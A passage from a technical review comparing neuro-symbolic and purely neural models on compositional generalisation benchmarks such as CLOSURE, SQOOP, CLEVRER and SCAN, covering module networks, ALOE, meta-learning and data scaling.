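Another approach is to make an ordinary parser more regular. In *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) repeatedly replaced the parser of a neural module network with a new one, trained briefly on the old parser's programs. Networks tend to learn regular patterns faster than exceptions, so brief training should pass on the patterns and lose the exceptions.

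Starting with 100 correct programs, this method raised the average accuracy of one module network on CLOSURE from about 60% to 70%. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on comparisons and from 37% to 56% on simple "or" questions. It fell from 40% to 34% on "and" questions, but that change is well within the variation between runs. A preference for regular patterns helps, but is apparently not enough to produce the right pattern.

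### Phrases instead of programs

The highest score on CLOSURE without any programs comes from a model that never writes one. In *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) introduced Grounded Latent Trees, or GLT. For every phrase in the question, GLT computes a vector for the phrase's meaning and a score for how likely each object is to be what the phrase refers to. It works upwards from single words:

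1. It compares each word with each object to get the first scores.
2. For a longer phrase, it considers every way of splitting the phrase in two and learns which splits are likely.
3. It combines the two parts by a weighted mixture of four operations: keep the objects of one part, take the intersection, take the union, or apply a learned network that compares the objects visually.
4. It chooses an answer from the vector and the objects for the whole question.

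The model learns all this from answers, with an object detector trained in advance. On CLOSURE it scored 96.1%, compared with 77.2% for NS-VQA, 72.4% for MAC and 60.1% for FiLM. (Bogin and colleagues noticed that the questions with a matching phrase inside a spatial one are ambiguous. In the example above, either the cube or the ball could be the same size as the red block. They therefore accepted either interpretation, as long as a model used it consistently.)

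They then changed one part of GLT at a time:

| Version | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 99.1% | 96.1% |
| No built-in intersection or union | 98.9% | 91.8% |
| Only the learned visual network | 99.0% | 83.8% |
| Each word's vector depends on the whole question | 98.9% | 87.5% |
| An ordinary sequence network computes the phrase vectors | 97.7% | 83.5% |

All five versions do well on CLEVR, so the difference shows only on the new questions. The scores of 91.8% and 87.5% varied by 10 to 12 points between runs, so they are less reliable than the others. The drop to 83.5% is much clearer, and suggests that it helps to compute a phrase's meaning from the meanings of its parts. FiLM and NS-VQA's parser both process the question as a whole, so a familiar phrase can mean something different in a new position.

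GLT did well on CLOSURE even though it separates perception from reasoning only partly. It passes sets of objects from phrase to phrase, much as NS-CL does, but its most important operation is a learned network that still uses the objects' visual features. Complete separation was therefore not necessary to do well on CLOSURE, nor was it enough for NS-VQA to do so.

The ranking changes again when people write the questions. CLEVR-Humans has about 32,000 human-written questions on CLEVR images, many of which use words or require reasoning steps that CLEVR lacks, such as "not" or "the smallest". After further training on these questions, MAC scored 81.5%, GLT 76.2%, FiLM 75.9% and NS-VQA 67.0%. Bogin and colleagues illustrate one limit of their approach with the question "What is the most common shape?" A model must group the objects by shape, count each group and compare the counts, but no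 phrase in the question corresponds to any of these steps.

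## Experiments that vary how much is separated

NS-CL and MAC differ in their detectors, training data and curricula as well as in whether they separate perception from reasoning, so any of these differences could contribute to a gap between their scores. A more direct test keeps the task fixed and changes one part of a model at a time. Most such experiments use neural module networks, because a designer can choose how many modules to use, how to connect them and how much information passes between them.

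### Giving neural models the objects

NS-CL might do well simply because it receives a list of objects. To check this, Mao and colleagues built versions of MAC and TbD that take object features instead of a grid of image features. They computed the features as they did for NS-CL and gave each scene room for 12 objects, filling any unused slots with zeros. Two other versions kept the image grid but used a mask to block attention to any part of the image without an object.

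| Model | All training images | 10% of the images |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| MAC with object features | 79.5% | 51.2% |
| MAC with masks | 98.7% | 68.4% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| TbD with object features | 84.1% | 52.6% |
| TbD with masks | 99.0% | 55.0% |
| NS-CL | 99.2% | 98.9% |

Object features made both models worse, so object input alone can't explain NS-CL's lead. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to the two architectures. TbD's convolutions combine neighbouring positions. This makes sense in an image, but the third and fourth objects in a list are neighbours only because the detector found them in that order. MAC's attention ignores the order but is poor at counting because it takes a weighted average. The average of two identical cubes is the same as the average of three.

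MAC and TbD were designed for image grids, so the experiment can't show how well a purely neural model designed for sets of objects would do. Such a model might do much better. The masks avoid this mismatch and hardly change the scores, but they add little information, because objects are easy to tell from CLEVR's plain background and the mask doesn't show where one object ends and the next begins.

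### SQOOP: tree or chain

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tests only whether models can relate two familiar objects that never appeared together in a training question. Its dataset, SQOOP, has images of five scattered letters or digits and questions such as "Is there an A left of a B?" With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each first character is paired with only one second character in training, which leaves 144 questions, each with about 7,000 images. Both characters are always in the image. When the answer is "no", some other character is in the right position relative to each of them, so a model has to check the pair.

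The module networks in this experiment have three learned modules, which receive the first character, the second character and the relation. Only the connections differ:

`Tree: relation( first(image), second(image) )`

`Chain: relation( second( first(image) ) )`

On the hardest version, the tree answered questions about new pairs almost perfectly, while the chain did barely better than guessing. MAC got 13.7% of the answers wrong and FiLM 34.7%. A chain whose modules all received the image as input did about as well as MAC and FiLM. The original chain did well when training covered every pair, so it could learn the task but failed to generalise.

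In the tree, the module that looks for B receives no information about the first character, whereas in the chain it receives the output of the module that looked for A. If B only ever followed A in training, the chain was never trained to find B after anything else. Five training runs of the chain barely agreed on the new questions, which suggests that the training data did not determine how the chain would answer them.

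In three of 15 runs, MAC found the right solution by itself, with an error rate of only about 0.5%. In those runs, one of its steps attended to the first character and another to the second. Doubling the length of its vectors lowered the average error to 4.6%, although the results still varied widely. A purely neural model can therefore learn to treat the two objects separately, but it doesn't do so reliably with ordinary training.

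### When the network has to learn its own layout

The tree's success depended on a designer who knew the right layout. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore let the network choose between tree and chain, starting from different probabilities. They used two kinds of module. "Residual" modules have separate weights for each word, while "Find" modules share their weights and use the word only to strengthen or weaken parts of the computation. These are the results on the hardest version:

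| Starting probability of the tree | Residual: final probability | Residual: errors | Find: final probability | Find: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.4% |

The network usually kept the layout it started with. The chain also fits the training questions, so switching layouts does little to reduce the training error. Even 0.1 is a high starting probability, since a more complicated task would have an enormous number of possible layouts. The Residual network that started at 0.5 never settled on either layout, but it still made few errors. On new pairs its tree was right about 99% of the time and its chain about 60%, and the tree's answers outweighed the chain's because they were more confident.

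In another test, the tree was fixed but each module had to learn which words to attend to. The network's error rate was 27.2% when each character had one partner in the training questions, 2.8% with two and 0.2% with 18. With two partners, nine of ten runs were almost perfect. Slightly more varied training questions could replace some of what the designer had built in.

SQOOP is good evidence for keeping the steps of reasoning apart, but it is no evidence for symbolic execution, because all the modules are learned networks that pass image features to each other.

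### How much information passes between modules

Every SQOOP question uses the same arrangement of modules, but CLOSURE questions require new arrangements. Bahdanau and colleagues supplied the correct programs for CLOSURE, so any errors had to come from perception or execution. They tested their own Vector-NMN and IEP's modules, which they call Tensor-NMN because each module passes a whole grid of features to the next.

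A Vector-NMN module passes on a single vector. It takes the name of its operation and the vectors from earlier modules, and computes from them the scaling numbers γ and β that FiLM computes from the question:

`γ, β = Network(operation, input 1, input 2)`

`output = maxpool( FiLM-blocks(image; γ, β) )`

The max-pooling step keeps only the largest value of each feature across the image, so the output does not record where that value occurred.

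| CLOSURE family | Tensor-NMN | Vector-NMN |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial inside matching | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Matching inside spatial | 79.3% | 98.7% |
| Comparison | 90.7% | 98.5% |
| Comparison, with spatial | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| "And" | 64.9% | 86.3% |
| "Or" | 44.8% | 91.5% |
| "Or", with spatial | 47.9% | 88.6% |
| Average | 73.8% | 94.4% |

Apart from the "and" questions, Vector-NMN did about as well on CLOSURE as on similar CLEVR questions. Its modules differ from IEP's in several ways, including shared filters, but further tests suggested that max-pooling was the main reason for the improvement. A plausible explanation is that a grid can hold details that only the usual next module can use, and in a new arrangement a different module comes next.

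Vector-NMN is less separated than IEP in one respect, because all its modules receive the image features, whereas in IEP only the first module of each branch does. The better design thus uses perception in every step of reasoning but restricts the information passed between steps. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning generalises because it has no access to the pixels.

Fixed code would have answered every question correctly if given the right programs and scene descriptions, so learned execution still loses some accuracy. But the gap nearly disappears when the programs come from a parser. Vector-NMN then averages 75.6%, compared with 77.2% for NS-VQA, which had the same kind of parser and a perfect description of the scene.

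Tensor modules failed on CLOSURE, although they had generalised perfectly on SQOOP when arranged in a tree. Bahdanau and colleagues leave the reason open, but one possibility is that SQOOP tests new words in a familiar arrangement, so each module always receives its input from the same place.

### Which stage should be modular

A module network has an encoder that extracts features from the image, modules that carry out the program, and a classifier that gives the answer. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* varied the number of separate networks at each of these three stages. A stage could use one network for all operations, one for each group of related operations (such as all those about colour), or one for each operation. The models received correct programs throughout.

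The main tests used handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness, giving 450 combinations. The models were trained on some of these combinations and tested on questions about others. Using a separate encoder for each group of operations gave the best results, in some cases about 15 points above the alternatives. Using a separate network for every operation did less well, and using a single network at each stage did worst. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not improve the results.

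On CoGenT, the same change gave Vector-NMN a modest advantage on the swapped colours:

| | One shared encoder | One encoder per group |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, colours as in training | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| All questions, colours swapped | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| "What shape?", colours swapped | 40% | 52% |
| "What colour?", colours swapped | 60% | 67% |
| "Same shape?", colours swapped | 89% | 79% |

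This change helped much less than hiding colour from NS-VQA's shape network, probably because an encoder used only for shape can still use colour as a cue. Restricting a network's input apparently matters more here than giving it separate weights.

The degree of modularity also mattered on a harder version of SQOOP, where each image contained only the two characters in the question. A tree with a separate module for each word scored 88.5%, and one with a single shared module scored 84%. With the original five characters, both had scored above 99%.

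### Modules made of Transformer layers

MAC and FiLM have very different architectures from module networks. Yamada and colleagues made a closer comparison by building Transformer Module Networks (TMN), in which each module is an ordinary Transformer layer. An 18-step program produces an 18-layer network. The standard Transformer they compared it with always has 12 layers and receives either the question or the correct program as text.

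They also tested two sources of image features. One was ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet, and the other was an object detector trained on Visual Genome, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Model | CLOSURE, ResNet | CLOSURE, detector | CoGenT swapped, ResNet | CoGenT swapped, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, question | 57.4% | 62.1% | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| Transformer, program as text | 64.5% | 64.5% | 81.7% | 88.7% |
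| TMN, modules in a row | 90.9% | 92.7% | 80.6% | 86.9% |
| TMN, modules in a tree | 95.4% | 96.4% | 80.1% | 86.4% |

On CLOSURE, the program alone added seven points, and using it to arrange the layers in a tree added another 31. On CoGenT, modules did not help, while the better image features added six to nine points to every model. These results fit the view that new questions mainly test how a model organises its computation, while new pairings of colour and shape mainly test perception. Comparisons on CoGenT between models with different pretraining are therefore unreliable.

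The second source of features changes both the pretraining and the input format, which becomes a list of regions instead of a grid. Object features had hurt MAC and TbD, but a Transformer handles lists well, so some of its gain may come from the format rather than the pretraining.

Yamada and colleagues then examined what made the modules useful by varying how they assigned layers to operations:

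| Assignment of operations to modules | Modules | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|
| One module per operation | 26 | 90.9% |
| Similar operations share a module | 12 | 93.7% |
| Random operations share a module | 12 | 93.0% |
| Modules follow a fixed order, whatever the operation | 12 | 68.4% |

These results are all for modules arranged in a row. The last version still adapts the number of layers to the program, so length alone doesn't explain the advantage. Size doesn't explain it either, since 12 modules have as many parameters as the standard Transformer. An operation evidently has to use the same weights wherever it appears. But a module doesn't need a single clear meaning, because random groups of operations did slightly better than one module per operation.

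The advantage was much smaller on photographs. Yamada and colleagues wrote 200 questions about GQA's images that combined phrases in new ways. The tree version of TMN scored 53.7%, the Transformer with programs 52.2% and the Transformer with questions 47.7%. The gap between the first two is within the variation between runs. One reason may be that GQA's programs have at most nine steps, compared with 26 in CLOSURE.

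### Changing the questions instead of the model

Variety in the training questions helped on SQOOP, and Rahimi, D'Amario and colleagues (2023), in *D3*, studied how much it can help. They trained models on deliberately biased questions about CLEVR scenes. In one experiment, counting questions in training mentioned only colour and size, while "Is there…?" questions mentioned only colour and shape. The test questions swapped size and shape. In another, questions that compared two objects' sizes always identified the objects by material in training and by colour in the test. The colours of cubes and cylinders also changed between training and test, as in CoGenT.

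Rahimi and colleagues then replaced 30% of the training questions with simple ones that mentioned a single attribute, such as "Is there a shiny object?", without the biased pairing:

| Model | Swapped attributes: biased | Swapped attributes: with simple questions | Comparisons: biased | Comparisons: with simple questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 33.6% | 64.2% | 49.3% | 56.3% |
| MAC | 46.6% | 71.1% | 53.3% | 56.6% |
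| Vector-NMN, own parser | 42.8% | 60.2% | 58.4% | 73.3% |
| Vector-NMN, correct programs | 45.4% | 66.7% | 66.3% | 83.3% |

On the swapped attributes, the simple questions improved every model's score by more than 17 points, much more than the difference between MAC and Vector-NMN. The architecture mattered more on comparisons, where Vector-NMN gained 15 to 17 points from the simple questions and MAC gained only three.

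Complete separation did poorly on longer questions. Rahimi and colleagues trained models on questions with two spatial relations, again with biased combinations, and tested them on other combinations. Their version of NS-VQA had the true list of objects and fixed code, so only its parser could make mistakes. It scored 16.0%, below MAC at 29.2% and Vector-NMN at 36.7%. MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model pretrained on many other datasets, scored 70.9% after further training on the same biased questions.

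Many of the errors came from confusing one kind of question with another. MAC answered a yes-or-no question with a number, or the reverse, about 48% of the time. Replacing 30% of the training questions with varied one-relation questions cut this rate to 9% and raised accuracy to 64.0% for MAC, 61.0% for Vector-NMN and only 31.7% for NS-VQA. When the varied questions had three relations instead, NS-VQA reached 99.4%. Its accuracy ranged from 16.0% to 99.4% depending only on which questions its parser had seen.

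The parser's design matters too. A standard parser performed poorly for Vector-NMN, so Rahimi and colleagues used one that chooses the operation ("filter") separately from its argument ("grey"). This raised the rate of correct programs by more than 40%.

Which model was more accurate also depended on the amount of data. With 100,000 questions of mixed difficulty, Vector-NMN was more accurate than MAC and less sensitive to the mixture. With 600,000, MAC was more accurate. Vector-NMN also fell further behind the version with correct programs, which suggests that its parser was limiting its accuracy.

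### Training perception and reasoning together

The module experiments leave open whether a system should learn perception and reasoning separately. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested this on pictures of number puzzles, asking whether learning to recognise symbols, which they call grounding, also enables a system to reason with them in new ways.

Their model, iLTN, keeps a table with the probability of each digit in each cell. It measures how well the table satisfies the puzzle's rules, such as "all digits in a row are different", and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent to satisfy them better. It then makes the values more definite and repeats the process. Training compares the table with the solution after every step *t* of *T*, and gives later steps slightly more weight:

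`loss = Σ_t 0.98^(T−t) · CrossEntropy(table_t, solution)`

Shahid and Rothe compared the full model with a "grounding-only" baseline, which produces the whole solution in one step:

| Test | Grounding-only | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9 after training on 0–4 | 8% | 62% |
| New arithmetic rules | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |
| Overall, as published | 11.3% | 51.2% |

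The full model's three scores average 50.0%, not 51.2%. Both models recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on, so the gap doesn't come from ordinary recognition errors.

Each test has only 50 puzzles, so the scores on hard puzzles represent two and 18 solved puzzles. The difference is too large to be chance, but with so few puzzles the full model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 50%.

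The baseline is a bigger problem. It trained on complete solutions, though its name suggests that it learned only to recognise digits. It also can't work in several steps, so the comparison mostly shows that hard puzzles need repeated inference. It doesn't test NS-CL's kind of separation, in which a fixed procedure does the reasoning. An ordinary Sudoku program is such a procedure, and it solves any valid puzzle without training if it gets the right digits.

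The third model in the experiment is a more direct test of separation. It had the same repeated reasoning as the full model but received the correct symbols instead of pictures. It scored 0.45 for satisfying the rules, compared with 0.76 for the full model, and 0.40 for step-by-step reasoning, compared with 0.85. Across the three tests, it solved an average of eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full model. If reasoning were independent of perception, receiving the correct symbols should have made the task easier.

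Shahid and Rothe suggest that uncertain input from perception makes the reasoning part more robust. Their results on new digits point to another possible reason. The full model could almost never name the digits 5 to 9, but its internal vectors for them were distinct, so it could still distinguish a 7 from an 8. ("Solving" these puzzles presumably means satisfying the rules, since a model that cannot name the digits could hardly write them in.) NS-CL can likewise compare two colours that it cannot name, whereas NS-VQA's table of labels would discard that information before reasoning began.

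## Purely neural models tested on the same abilities

MAC and FiLM, the purely neural models in most of these comparisons, may be weak baselines. Later studies gave neural networks better inputs, different training or more data, without adding programs or fixed operations.

### CLEVRER: physical and counterfactual questions

Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVRER*, replaced CLEVR's still images with 20,000 five-second videos of similar objects that move across a table and collide. The questions are of four types:

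| Type | Example | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | How many metal objects are moving when the video ends? | 29.2% |
| Explanatory | Which of these is responsible for the collision between the two cubes? | 8.1% |
| Predictive | What will happen next? | 25.5% |
| Counterfactual | Without the grey object, which event will happen? | 10.3% |

Descriptive questions have one-word answers. The other types list up to four options, and a model must judge every option correctly to score.

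Yi and colleagues built NS-DR for these questions by adding a model of physics to the design of NS-VQA. A detector labels the objects in each frame. A graph network, with objects as nodes and their interactions as links, predicts how the objects move and collide. The question's program then runs on the resulting list of objects and events. NS-DR needs labels for objects and collisions, as well as 1,000 annotated programs.

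Its successor, DCL, learns concepts such as "blue" and "collide" from answers, as NS-CL does. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning*, still used the 1,000 programs and a pretrained object detector. To answer "What will happen without the cylinder?", DCL deletes the cylinder's node from the graph and predicts where the other objects would go. It then pastes their images at the predicted positions and applies its usual concepts to the new frames, so answers about these hypothetical scenes can also improve its concept of a collision.

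*Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) presents ALOE, which uses MONet, a network that learns without labels to divide each frame among eight slots. With 25 frames, this gives 200 object vectors. A Transformer receives these vectors together with the words of the question, and in each layer every object and word can draw information from all the others. A small network then turns one extra vector from the Transformer into the answer. ALOE has no programs, named concepts, physics model or fixed operations.

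ALOE also learns from the videos themselves. During training, Ding and colleagues hid some of the object vectors and had the Transformer reconstruct them from the rest:

`loss = answer loss + λ · Σ ‖ predicted object − hidden object ‖²`

To fill the gaps well, the network has to learn something about how objects move. These are the results on CLEVRER:

| Model | Labels besides answers | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
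|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | None | 85.6% | 12.5% | 16.5% | 13.7% |
| MAC with labelled objects | Object outlines and attributes | 86.4% | 22.3% | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| TbD | 1,000 programs | 79.5% | 3.8% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| NS-DR | Outlines, attributes, collisions, 1,000 programs | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
| DCL | 1,000 programs | 90.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 46.5% |
| ALOE | None | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |

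In 2019, NS-DR was far ahead of every neural model on the last three types of question, which looked like clear evidence for separating perception from reasoning. ALOE then beat both symbolic systems on all four types with fewer labels. It is still in use. *Causal-JEPA* (2026), a model that learns how objects move, relies on ALOE to answer CLEVRER's questions.

ALOE's 29-point lead on counterfactual questions probably comes from weaknesses in DCL's physics prediction rather than its executor. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of DCL with labels for attributes and collisions, and it scored only 46.9%, so better recognition hardly helped. They name long-term prediction of motion as the main thing to improve. This explanation fits ALOE's 13-point lead on explanatory questions less well, because those questions concern only events in the video.

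### What ALOE's result can show

CLEVRER's training and test sets come from the same generator with the same settings, so ALOE's scores don't measure systematic generalisation. They do show that a network can learn this kind of reasoning without a symbolic executor.

Many of the counterfactual questions can also be answered without counterfactual reasoning. Ding and colleagues found that about 47% of them remove an object that never hit anything, so the removal changes nothing. Of the rest, a program that ignores the word "without" and describes the actual video gets about 45% right. That leaves about 29% of the questions (0.53 × 0.55) that require counterfactual reasoning. ALOE scored 59.8% on these, well above guessing and above DCL's average for all counterfactual questions.

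ACRE, another of ALOE's tests, does change the data between training and test. Each problem has six images of objects on a machine that lights up if at least one of them is a "Blicket", and the model must say whether a new set of objects would light it. Suppose A and B together light the machine, and so does B alone. A might be a Blicket or might not, so the right answer for A alone is "undetermined". In one version of ACRE, the objects' visual features differ between training and test. In the other, the number of images with a lit machine differs:

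| Model | New visual features | New number of lit machines |
|---|---|---|
| NS-OPT (neuro-symbolic) | 69.0% | 67.4% |
| ALOE | 91.8% | 93.9% |

This is better evidence that a purely neural model can generalise, although NS-OPT is a poor representative of models that separate perception from reasoning. On problems like the one about A and B, NS-OPT scored about 16%, which is worse than guessing randomly among the three answers, so its reasoning procedure evidently doesn't suit them. NS-OPT did better than ALOE on problems that required combining evidence from several images, scoring 88.4% to ALOE's 71.2% in the version with a new number of lit machines.

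ALOE is also less unstructured than its lack of programs suggests. Ding and colleagues changed one part at a time:

| Version | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |
| No reconstruction of hidden objects | 91.0% | 92.8% | 82.8% | 68.7% |
| Objects compared within frames, then whole frames compared | 80.6% | 87.4% | 73.5% | 55.1% |
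| Image grid instead of objects | 74.9% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 32.4% |
| Plain layers instead of attention | 45.4% | 16.0% | 27.7% | 9.9% |

Without object slots, ALOE scores lower than NS-DR on every type of question. Unlike MAC and TbD, a Transformer handles a list of objects well, and ALOE scored 99.5% on ordinary CLEVR when given the true object outlines. Dividing the scene into objects therefore seems to matter more on these tasks than running a program on the objects.

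Separation still has an advantage when data are scarce. When ALOE had answers for only half of CLEVRER's training videos, its counterfactual score fell from 75.6% to 37%, even though it was still trained to reconstruct all the videos. Without the reconstruction training, it fell to 13%, barely above guessing. Chen and colleagues compared DCL with MAC on real videos of block towers, with only 393 training videos. DCL scored 92.6% and MAC 87.7%, with the largest gap on counting.

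DCL's concepts can also be reused. Chen and colleagues trained a new parser for phrases such as "the metal cube that is moving when the video ends" and left the rest of the system unchanged. DCL then located the described object 91.9% of the time, compared with 34.4% for an existing neural model. The same ALOE architecture worked on CLEVRER, ACRE and CATER, which involves tracking hidden objects, but it had to be trained separately for each. NS-DR would need new hand-written operations for each.

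### Training a network to learn new words

Meta-learning trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used it to teach an ordinary Transformer to combine words it has only just met. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. It involves no images. The network translates invented words into rows of coloured circles, and each problem, or episode, has its own small grammar. For example:

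| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| fep | repeat the colour before it three times |
| blicket | put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it |
| kiki | swap what comes before it with what comes after it |

In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the first three words give green, red, green. "Kiki" then puts the blue from "lug" first, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

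The network never receives the grammar. Its input is a new phrase followed by up to 14 phrases with their translations, all in one long string, and training rewards it for the right translation of the new phrase:

`loss = −log Pr[translation | new phrase, example phrases with translations]`

The network trains on 100,000 episodes, each with a randomly generated grammar. "Dax" may mean "red" in one episode and "repeat twice" in the next, so the network has to infer the meanings from the examples and combine them rather than memorise them. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it has to handle a new grammar from the examples alone.

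Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people:

| | People | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translations | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni deliberately trained this version on some wrong translations, of the kinds people make and at about the same rate. It is more telling that the best of ten training runs got every phrase right when the network gave its most probable answer.

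Lake and Baroni also tested MLC on SCAN, the task of translating commands into actions. When "jump" appeared only by itself in training, an ordinary Transformer failed on 99.3% of the commands that combined it with other words, while MLC failed on 0.2%. For this test, they swapped the meanings of words of the same type from one episode to the next. Through this practice, the network learned that such words are interchangeable, which NS-CL's placeholders impose by rule.

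MLC has limits similar to NS-CL's. It failed on every SCAN command that required a longer series of actions than those in training, while the grammar-based parser G2L2 scored 100% on the same test. MLC also failed on all the new sentence structures in COGS, a test of translating sentences into logic. Lake and Baroni conclude that MLC works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the phrases within it are new.

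### Objections to meta-learning

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test episodes resemble the training episodes too closely. If one ignores which word or colour stands for what, 179 of the 200 validation episodes use a set of operations that occurred in training. The network might have memorised those sets and only need to work out which word goes with which operation.

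Woydt and colleagues also ran every test phrase ten times. In the three worst of the 200 episodes, the network was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In one of these, it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "three times", although the examples distinguished the two. They seem to have used the version that Lake and Baroni trained to make human-like errors, so some mistakes are to be expected.

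Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) avoided this problem in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* by testing the version trained only on correct translations. They kept the grammar and examples from the human experiment, generated 100 new phrases, and tested each phrase under every assignment of words to colours. The network translated 51 phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under some, and 25 under none.

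One phrase differs only slightly in structure from another that the network handled well. The network's accuracy on this phrase was 62% when green was the colour that appeared only by itself in the examples, and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%. A system that had learned the rules would be unaffected by the colour or the order.

The same network also couldn't learn rules slightly different from those in its training, which produced between two and eight circles. It could learn a word that repeats a colour three times, but not one that repeats it nine times or one that leaves it as it is. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks without any rules of length four. These could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though their training had included repeating things three and five times.

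This is strong evidence that MLC does not produce general rules, though the comparison with people is incomplete. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to have no trouble with the missing rule, but they did not test anyone on the new phrases, and people made mistakes on nearly a fifth of the original ones. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* provides some independent support for the method, since networks trained by meta-learning correctly handled pairs of colours and animals that were missing from their examples.

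Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that systematic behaviour alone would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic. That matters for psychology, but not for whether separating perception from reasoning makes a system more accurate. Symbols may not provide the explanation either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that representations built from parts do not guarantee systematicity. NS-VQA's results fit this argument, since it builds programs from reusable parts but often built the wrong programs on CLOSURE.

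Woydt and colleagues think a network needs to check its rules against the examples and correct them before it answers, which MLC cannot do because it translates in one pass. They see language models trained to reason in steps as progress in that direction.

### More data and larger networks

Perhaps an ordinary network needs neither separation nor special training, only enough examples. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested this with an artificial task in which they controlled every combination. The task has *M* modules, each of which is a grid of numbers, Θ. A combination picks up to *K* of them, gives each a strength *z* between 0.5 and 1, and adds them up to form a small network:

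`f(x) = Ω · ReLU( Σ_k z_k · Θ_k · x )`

Here *x* is a list of random numbers, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final layer that all combinations share. A second, ordinary network learns to predict *f*(*x*) from *x* and a description of the combination. It trains on some combinations and is tested on others.

There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16 and 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32, before counting the different strengths. The number of combinations needed for training grew much more slowly than this total. Larger networks also did better on new combinations, although they had more capacity to memorise the ones they were trained on. With 16 modules, three at a time, the best networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction, whether the description was a list of strengths, an English instruction or a set of worked examples.

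Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate any such task to within an error of ε with a number of neurons on the order of:

`1/√ε + M`

The network's size therefore grows in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination would take a number of neurons that grows roughly as *M* to the power *K*. One would expect a term like 1/√ε when a network approximates a curve with straight segments, since the error falls as the inverse square of the number of segments. The theorem shows only that a suitable network exists. Whether gradient descent will find it is an open question, and the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

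Scale alone was not enough, because the training combinations also had to meet certain conditions:

- Every module must occur in training.
- The modules must be connected. If some modules only ever occur with each other and never with the rest, different rules can fit the training data equally well and disagree on new combinations.
- No module should be very rare. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few rare ones clearly lowered accuracy.

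CoGenT meets these conditions if one treats colours and shapes as modules, because its spheres come in every colour, which connects the cubes' colours with the cylinders'. Purely neural models still fail on it, so the conditions are evidently not sufficient for images. One difference is that Redhardt and colleagues tell the network which modules to combine, while a model on CoGenT has to recognise colour and shape from pixels. Their experiment is closer to giving a module network the correct program, so it shows that learned execution can generalise without built-in modules but provides little evidence about perception.

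Some networks failed to generalise even when the input described the combination exactly. A linear formula could recover the modules from the activity of the inner layers in networks that generalised well, but this information had faded in the deeper layers of those that failed. Giving a neural reasoner a clean description, as a separate perception module would, is therefore not enough by itself to ensure generalisation.

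Redhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in four image generators, which they asked for pictures such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. The generators often failed on some kinds of request, mostly those whose parts were hard to recover from the generators' inner layers. This is only a correlation, and a vision-language model judged the pictures.

With real images, nobody knows the full list of modules, so it is hard to tell whether a training set covers them well enough. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) changed the amount of data and the variety of combinations separately in controlled experiments on images. They found that generalisation improved with more variety, but not with more data without more variety. This agrees with the effect of varied questions on MAC and Vector-NMN.

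Larger models have not always been better at new combinations in language either. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues tested language models with up to 540 billion parameters on translating sentences into formal programs, as NS-CL's parser does. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), further training on the task generally helped larger models no more than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Larger models did do better than smaller ones when both only received examples in their input, but smaller models with further training still beat them. These language models date from 2022 and are much weaker than current ones.

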